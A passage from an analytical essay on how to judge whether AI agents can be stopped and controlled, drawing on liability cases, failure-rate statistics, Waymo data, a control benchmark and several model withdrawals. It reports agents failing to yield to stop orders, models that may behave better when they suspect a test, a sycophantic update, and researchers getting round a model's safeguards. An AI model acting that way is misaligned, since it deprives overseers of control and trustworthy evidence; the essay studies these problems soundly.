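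Allowing people to create a risk also doesn't excuse them from compensating those they harm. Florida lets people drive cars with Autopilot, but its law still allowed the jury to award damages against Tesla. A legislature could take away victims' right to damages, but only by deciding to do so, not by staying silent about a new kind of AI system.

Even a clear and well-informed vote would mostly be evidence of whether an agent is acceptable, not whether anyone can stop it in time. A regulator could find that out by testing the agent before release, including in scenarios where it harms people who don't use it. The results would be good evidence of control even if the public had only narrowly voted to give the regulator the power to test.

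## What a record of trouble-free use can show

A regulator can test an AI agent before release. Once the agent has been on sale for a few years, its developer can also offer as evidence that people have used it for millions of tasks and nobody has reported that it failed to stop. This is a better argument than popularity because its strength depends on whether this use would have exposed a failure, not on whether anyone likes the agent.

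Makers of ladders, forklifts and shotguns have made much the same argument for decades, so judges have had to decide when a jury should hear it.

### When a jury may hear that nothing went wrong before

In November 1986 Louise Spino climbed a household ladder, heard a crack, fell and broke her leg. She and her husband said one of the ladder's legs had split because it lacked an anti-split device, which the maker, Tilley, fitted to its commercial ladders. Tilley's president testified that the company had sold over 100,000 ladders of this type and knew of no similar claim. The trial judge examined the company's log of complaints and found it comprehensive. The jury found no defect.

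In *Spino v. John S. Tilley Ladder Co* (1997), the Spinos asked the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania to always exclude evidence that a product had no earlier accidents. The judges refused because they saw little logic in letting juries hear about earlier accidents but never about their absence. The maker must first show that it would have known of similar accidents with the same product. Even then, a clean record doesn't oblige the jury to find the design sound. The Spinos' lawyer objected that the maker's log left out splits that hurt nobody and injuries that nobody reported. The courts thought these gaps might weaken the evidence but didn't make it inadmissible.

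The manufacturer Beloit had less evidence of trouble-free use. Paul Forrest, a paper mill worker, was clearing a jam when his hand went into the rollers of Beloit's gloss calender, a machine for finishing paper. Two workers with 17 and 35 years at the mill said they knew of no earlier accident on it. Beloit's lawyer told the jury that Forrest's was "the only accident we know of, in thirty-six years". But Beloit had sold these machines to many customers over several decades, and its former chief engineer knew of no records of accidents or complaints.

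In *Forrest v. Beloit* (2005), the Third Circuit ordered a new trial. It found that courts usually require three things before they admit a clean record:

- **Similarity.** The record concerns practically identical products, used in similar circumstances.
- **Breadth.** The maker can say how many it sold and how much people used them.
- **Awareness.** The maker would probably have heard about accidents if there had been any.

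Beloit's evidence covered one machine out of many, and nobody could say what had happened on the others. Judge Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result, added that one of the two workers was never asked whether he would have known of accidents that happened when he wasn't there.

The number of units matters less than one might expect. The cases the Third Circuit collected include one about 1.9 million Honda cars and another about 87 machines. In the second case, the company's president testified that he would have heard about any accident or claim.

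Wide sales can even make a clean record harder to check. In *Jones v. Pak-Mor Mfg. Co.* (1985), a Supreme Court of Arizona case, a garbage compactor manufacturer had sold thousands of machines over 26 years. It wanted to say that nobody had made a claim for an injury like that of Jerry Jones, whose leg was pinned against a fence while he was riding on the side of the machine. The court observed that if millions of people use a product and a few of them suffer serious injuries each year, a claimant will find it almost impossible to prove that those injuries occurred. It thought judges should generally exclude a company's bare statement that it had never heard of an accident. A company could offer better evidence by, for example, surveying its customers or having its retailers collect accident reports.

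The similarity requirement also applies to injured people who cite earlier accidents. Tesla relied on this requirement when it complained that the jury in the Key Largo case had heard about other crashes.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of ignoring a stop order, and each order is independent of the others. The probability that it obeys *n* orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians often look for the value at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

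$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. One million isn't enough, because a system that fails once in a million trials on average would still have a 37% chance of getting through the first million without a failure.

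Likelihood ratios also show that a clean record can be very strong evidence against frequent failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Suppose one agent never fails and another fails, on average, once in 100,000 trials. A million trials without a failure favour the first agent by a ratio of about 22,000. If the second agent instead fails once in 10 million trials, the ratio is only about 1.1.

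The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania recalled an earlier case in which a guest blamed the Hotel Hershey's shrimp creole for making him ill. The hotel had told the jury that twenty other guests ate the dish that day and none complained. This is strong evidence that the whole pot wasn't bad, since most of them would then have been ill too. It is very weak evidence against a single bad shrimp in his portion, because if portions go bad independently, the upper bound on the share of bad ones is about 14%.

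### Counting the uses that would have exposed a failure

A developer who divides 3 by the number of tasks its agent has completed will usually get a bound that is far too low. Most tasks don't test the control in question, and the developer doesn't hear about every failure. Let *s* be the share of tasks that really put the control to the test, and *r* the probability that a failure reaches whoever is citing the record. If *n* tasks have produced no reported failure, the bound becomes

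$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \times s \times r}$$

The courts' three conditions all appear in this formula. Breadth is *n*, similarity affects *s*, and awareness is *r*. The table applies the formula to an email agent that has completed 10 million tasks with no reports of the failure in question. The values of *s* and *r* are invented.

| What the record is meant to show | *s* | *r* | Upper bound on the failure rate |
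|---|---|---|---|
| The agent replies in the right language | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| It doesn't copy private records to the wrong place | 1 | 0.001 | 1 in 3,300 |
| It stops when its owner tells it to | 1 in 50,000 | 0.5 | 3 in 100 |
| It stops when told to, but nobody collects reports | 1 in 50,000 | 0 | None |

The 10 million tasks include only 200 stop orders, and half of any failures would go unreported. The agent could therefore ignore one stop order in 33 and still have this record. In the last row, the record is compatible with an agent that never stops, and having more users wouldn't change that. More users also wouldn't reveal faults that users like, since nobody complains about those.

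Doubling the number of users halves each of the first three bounds. Better records can tighten a bound much more. If the developer logged every copy the agent makes and checked where it went, *r* in the second row might rise from 0.001 to 0.5, which would make that bound 500 times tighter with the same number of users.

### Driverless cars as the best case

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, or roughly 3 divided by the human rate. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an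 hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million.

Testing takes much longer if the cars do occasionally kill people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take some 8.8 billion miles of driving. They concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the public started using them.

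The miles have since accumulated, mostly with paying passengers on board. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Difference in number |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
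| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small could be partly due to luck, but even if Waymo's true rate were three times as high, it would still be about 84% below the human rate. Waymo's distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the two can't be compared directly because their figure was for miles without a death, and Waymo's first category includes serious injuries as well as deaths.

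This record meets the courts' conditions unusually well. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and the car's sensors make a collision hard to miss. The federal road safety agency estimates that about a third of injury crashes with human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts for this underreporting when it compares its injury crashes with those of human drivers. It also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most. It counts anyone hurt in the crash, including people who never chose to ride in a Waymo.

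IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes similar results from another study, by a research institute that American insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, restricts the findings to the vehicles examined. It also says the method used to classify crash descriptions will be unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. Awareness of crashes could therefore get worse as the fleet grows.

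We can learn things from Waymo's record that its number of customers could not show, because the distance driven is known, reports are compulsory, and there are human drivers to compare it with. Few AI systems meet all three conditions. A chatbot's developer may know how many conversations the chatbot has had, but no law requires users to report bad advice, and there is no agreed count of how often human advisers give it.

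Even Waymo doesn't treat its record as proof that its cars are safe enough. It says it makes that judgement before each release, using a structured argument backed by evidence, called a safety case, and then uses crash data to help check it. The data are mainly about safety. They are decent evidence that the cars do what Waymo wants on the road, but they don't include how often someone ordered a car to pull over or whether it did.

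### Why an AI system's record goes out of date

Spino's ladder was much the same as the ones Tilley had sold for years, but an AI system can change overnight under the same name. ChatGPT's users had a long record with GPT-4o when OpenAI released the sycophantic update in April 2025, and that record did not show how the new version would behave.

Suppose an agent receives 100,000 stop orders a day, a generous assumption. It then needs 30 days without a failure to stop to bring the bound on its failure rate down to one in a million. If the developer replaces the model every two weeks, no version runs long enough to reach that bound. Part of the record can often be carried over after an update, since a change such as a redesigned menu shouldn't affect how the agent stops. But when a developer retrains the model itself, it is hard to know which behaviors have survived, so giving the old trials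 full weight would be risky.

New tools change the conditions of use even if the model stays the same. A chatbot that has answered a billion questions has no record of handling payments when it first gains access to its users' bank accounts. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the setting in which people evaluated a system and the one in which it works. Summer Yue's move from a test inbox to her real one was a small example.

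Waymo is about to face the same problem. Its data come from cities with little or no snow, and in July 2026 it said it was preparing to run without a human specialist in Denver, where it snows a lot. It had also begun to drive a new model of car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, but it put a specialist back behind the wheel rather than assume that its record with other cars would carry over.

Some failures are also too rare to have occurred yet. Clymer and colleagues call the inputs that cause them *black swans*. These inputs are so unusual that an evaluation may never include one, but common enough to turn up once the system is in wide use. More users help to find them only if those users use the system in different situations. Suppose an agent ignores stop orders when its provider's servers are overloaded, and the servers are overloaded on one day in 500. There is a 48% chance that a year passes without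 an overload. This chance is the same for a thousand users as for a billion, because an overload makes the agent ignore stop orders from all of them on the same day.

Here the popular agent has no better record than the obscure one, and the popular agent will do far more damage. An engineer who thought of the possibility could find the fault in an afternoon by overloading a test server.

### The case for releasing systems gradually

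If use reveals what tests miss, a developer has a reason to release early. OpenAI has made this argument for years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had to keep learning by releasing less powerful versions first, to avoid having just one chance to get things right. He added that a gradual transition would give the public and governments time to adapt and make rules. Altman acknowledged that the dangers of release might one day outweigh the benefits, and said that OpenAI would then change its plans.

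This argument has a lot of merit. Nobody can list in advance everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, and a developer that kept its systems secret until they were very powerful would have no experience of fixing them. The GPT-4o episode supports the argument to some extent, since the release exposed a fault that OpenAI's standard tests had missed. But by then the update had reached people who were using ChatGPT for personal advice, and expert testers had already warned the company.

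How well gradual release works depends on how bad a single failure is. Suppose a developer gives an agent to a small group, sees no failures in 100,000 tasks, and then expands to a million. The first stage is compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 100,000, so the second could bring 30 failures. In general, if each stage is ten times as large as all the use before it, a record without failures is compatible with about 30 failures in the next stage, however many stages have gone well. That is acceptable if a failure means a badly written letter, and learning from the 30 letters will improve the agent. If one failure could empty a pension fund or shut down a hospital, the developer might discover the problem only after serious harm had been done.

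Bystanders are a problem here too, because the people who receive an email agent's messages haven't volunteered to take part in its early testing. Altman's argument also assumes that the developer can learn about stronger versions from weaker ones. That is true of many faults, but a weak model that never tried to get around a restriction may have lacked the ability.

Gradual release is most useful when failures are visible, reversible and fairly minor, and when the developer would stop the expansion if it saw one. A developer can make these conditions more likely by logging what the agent does, building an undo function and deciding in advance what would halt the expansion. Without such preparations, a slow release may do no more than add users gradually.

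### Testing control directly

Testers can check whether a system will stop without waiting until someone needs to stop it. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue that AI safety research should treat controllability as a separate goal from training models to behave well. They define a controllable system as one that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs, and that keeps its ordinary usefulness when nobody intervenes. Summer Yue's agent failed to meet a similar definition of control.

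To measure this, the researchers built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks, with 150 in each of six risk categories. Each task has an objective, a safety or control condition, a forbidden action, and a criterion for judging whether the agent took that action anyway. They ran the tasks on OpenClaw, the program Yue used, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the underlying model.

| Version of the agent | Share of tasks in which it failed to yield |
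|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | 63% |
| With publicly available safety add-ons | 58% |
| With an automated system for selecting its skills | 59% |

The add-ons helped a little, and the difference between the two improved versions is small enough to be due to chance. The results on these 900 tasks are much better evidence of whether OpenClaw's owners could control it than its popularity is.

However, Li and colleagues chose tasks that would create a conflict between the objective and the restriction, and generated many of them with techniques that people use to trick AI models. The 63% therefore doesn't measure how often OpenClaw disobeys its owners in daily life. The score also combines different sorts of failure, so it doesn't show how often a plain order to stop would work. The main experiments cover one agent program and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. The paper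 also has a small inconsistency, describing six categories in the text but seven in a chart caption. The experiments are evidence of a problem, but they didn't test the solution the paper recommends, an architecture with control built in.

A good score would have needed equally careful interpretation, because a few hundred tests can show that a control fails often but can't show that it almost never fails. If an agent had yielded in all 900 tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 300, and only for tasks like these. At that rate, an agent that gets thousands of such orders a day could still disobey several times a day.

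A system may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in ordinary use. The output of recent Claude models, for example, sometimes includes a suspicion that they are in a test, which can make their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model behaves better in situations it recognises as possible tests, a clean test record fails the courts' condition of similarity, as do years of ordinary use in which nobody has pressed the stop button.

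A developer could partly solve this problem by testing the agent during ordinary use. With its customers' agreement, it could send stop orders during a random one in 10,000 of the agent's harmless live tasks and record whether and how quickly the agent halted. An agent that completes 10 million such tasks a year would face 1,000 orders. If it obeyed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3%, compared with 3% from the owners' stop orders and complaints in the earlier example. The developer would still need separate tests for dangerous tasks.

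## How wide adoption can weaken control

An AI agent might obey every stop order in such a test and still be hard to stop in practice, because the people who would give the order can no longer do their work without the agent. So adoption may be a sign of how much control people have, but it can also reduce that control.

### The dilemma of control

The best-known account of this problem is the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't predict its effects on society. By the time they know the effects, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and change is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). Collingridge gives the example of cars, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee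 the air pollution they would cause.

To illustrate the dilemma, suppose an email agent has a fault that will cost each user $30 if the agent stays in use. Giving up the agent costs a user nothing on the first day, but the cost rises by $5 a month as people arrange their work around the agent. For the first six months, withdrawing it is worthwhile. If the fault is discovered only after a year, giving up the agent costs each user $60, so living with the fault is cheaper.

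How hard an agent is to stop depends on how much each user relies on it, not on the number of users, because adding users increases the harm it does and the disruption from stopping it in equal proportion. A chatbot that a billion people use for trivia may be easier to disconnect than an agent that one hospital uses to run its wards.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could later reverse or correct. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. In the example, a feature that makes it easy to switch agents might halve the monthly increase to $2.50, which would keep withdrawal worthwhile for a full year.

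### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

The US military recently found it hard to give up an AI model. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. The Pentagon later wanted the right to use AI models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Fortune (2026) reports that he demanded an immediate stop but gave the Pentagon six months to comply.

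Three weeks later, Air Force Times (2026) published interviews with staff and contractors, some of whom were trying to comply and others to avoid complying. Much of the difficulty came from other systems that depended on Claude. Maven, Palantir's platform for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets, used workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. The head of another contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, at least twice as long as the deadline allowed.

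Habit mattered too. One contractor said the Pentagon's IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still building things with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline.

Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, which was slower. They still knew how to do it after less than a year with Claude, but they might not after ten years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls one cause of this loss of skill *anticipatory disinvestment*. If people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it, so the skill can start to disappear before the AI is ready. The paper argues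 this from incentives and doesn't measure how fast it happens.

In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. Dependence seems to have delayed the change by weeks and made it more expensive, but didn't prevent it. The resistance is also ambiguous evidence, because many staff thought that Claude was better than the alternatives and that the order was a mistake. They might have moved faster if someone had found a dangerous fault in Claude.

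### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Consumers can become attached to a model without building anything on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. So many paying customers protested that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that subscribers got the model back and that some had grown attached to it. GPT-4o was known for trying to please people, even apart from the April 2025 update that OpenAI had withdrawn because it made the model flatter users.

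OpenAI (2026) explained its reasons in a post on 29 January 2026. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company says their feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It said that with those improvements in place, it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use.

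The 0.1% figure probably understates users' attachment to GPT-4o. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of them weren't paying and so couldn't have chosen the model. It could also represent a lot of people, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions of the model before it was retired. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on the planned date, but says in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that software developers could still connect to it.

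OpenAI was always technically able to remove GPT-4o, and it did so in August. Users made the company change its mind in a day, and for the next six months it was unwilling to upset the customers who wanted the model. Their influence can be seen as a success for public control, but they were defending the model's manner, and they would presumably have defended it just as hard if it had had a serious fault they couldn't see. The people suing OpenAI allege that GPT-4o did have such faults. None of the reasons the company gave for bringing it back or for retiring it concerned safety.

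### When institutions depend on AI

Companies and workers can have more to lose than attached users do, and they can lobby. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates Collingridge's dilemma to say that by the time people understand a technology's risks, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed, and they obstruct attempts to control it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their employees, and the service and infrastructure firms that depend on them.

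Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They think that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

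If AI does most of the work, people lose much of this influence. A strike has little effect when AI can replace the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies may come to resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because little of its revenue comes from them. People might ask the state to share the wealth, but they would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying for more automation. Kulveit and colleagues believe this process could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

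No AI system has to disobey anyone for this to happen. A firm that checks every AI decision loses business to one that doesn't, so each manager has a good reason to check less. Each firm might still be able to stop its own agents whenever it liked, while people in general could no longer influence what the economy produces. Control at one level would coexist with a loss of control at another, as it did for a while at Klarna. (This is a much larger loss than the one in the study of Claude conversations, which also used the word "disempowerment" but for the distortion of individual users' beliefs and choices.)

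Jedlička's main objection is that people would fight back, whereas in this scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Countries also differ. The European Union may protect workers more than the United States does, and China's government has more control over its companies. Jedlička therefore thinks many futures are possible, some with open conflict.

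Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that the same pressures act on the economy, culture and the state at once, and that AI surveillance could make protest ineffective. That seems too pessimistic as a prediction for every country, but the examples of resistance don't refute it. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the writers' strike had some effect because studios still needed writers. If resistance works mainly while institutions need people, it has to come early, when the harm is hardest to see. Public protest also doesn't always favour human control, since GPT-4o's users protested to keep the model available.

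### How adoption can strengthen control

Popularity also attracts people who look for faults, as Polinsky and Shavell argued about drugs and cars, and brings in money to pay the engineers who fix them. It can also lead governments to act. All of this happened unusually quickly in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Both were off before midnight. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it couldn't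 reliably check users' nationality on the spot. Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, told customers it was revoking access in all regions (notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026).

Users could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June could get partial refunds if they cancelled by 20 June. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and everyone else regained access to the models on 1 July.

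Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. In the month before launch, the company had already doubled the number of people working on such safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which a firm with few customers could hardly have done. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models. In August the administration completed a framework for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

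A government can have a leading AI model switched off within hours, but it is less clear whether it can do so reliably when it matters most. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds export control law a strained basis for the US order, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's main point was that the bypass was minor, but only three days after release it was also citing the size of the model's audience as a reason not to recall it.

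The three days matter for another reason. Hardly anyone can have come to depend on Fable 5 in that time, and its users had a good substitute. Other withdrawals took longer when people had used the system for longer:

| What someone withdrew | Time in use beforehand | How long the withdrawal took |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days | Under 7 hours |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | About 4 days | About a day |
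| Claude in the Pentagon's classified work | Over 7 months | About 7 months (expected) |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Over a year | About 6 months, counting from the first attempt |

Collingridge would predict this pattern, but four cases can't establish it. The reasons for the withdrawals differed, and the Pentagon chose to allow six months. It could have switched Claude off much sooner if it had been willing to lose the work that depended on it.

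If the pattern is real, popularity can be good evidence that people could control a system when they adopted it, but weaker evidence that they still can. In the market argument, learning that the refund agent was popular raised the probability that it was controllable from 50% to 90%. Suppose that shops then let go of the staff who could process refunds by hand, and that a shop which could once have stopped the agent now has only a 50% chance of still being able to. The probability of control falls to 45%, which is lower than the original 50%.

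### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it is a hosted model, which runs on servers belonging to the company and its cloud partners. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for anyone to download and run. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can take down the download page and ask people to delete their copies, and a government can ban its use, but neither can delete the copies on other people's computers. If the owners of a million copies delete 99% of them, 10,000 remain, and anyone who has one can make more.

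An open-weight model can no longer be fully recalled after the first few downloads, whether or not it becomes popular. It is also harder to repair, because someone running it can leave out a safety filter. By contrast, Anthropic's new classifier protected everyone at once because every request to Fable 5 passes through it.

This limits what the June order could have achieved. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one of the weaknesses, every model it tested could do it. These included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of its Kimi models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the result was unremarkable, but if its test is right, switching off Fable 5 didn't take that ability away from anyone.

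Open weights give people who run a model themselves more control over it. They can switch off their own copies without anyone's permission, and no company can retire the model, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o, or change it overnight, as Stella Laurenzo's team at AMD complained Anthropic had done with Claude. Moving control from the company to users may be good for a private writing assistant, but it is worse for a model that people can use to break into other people's computers, because the victims can't ask a company to shut it down. The developer may not know how many copies are running, since nobody has to report them.
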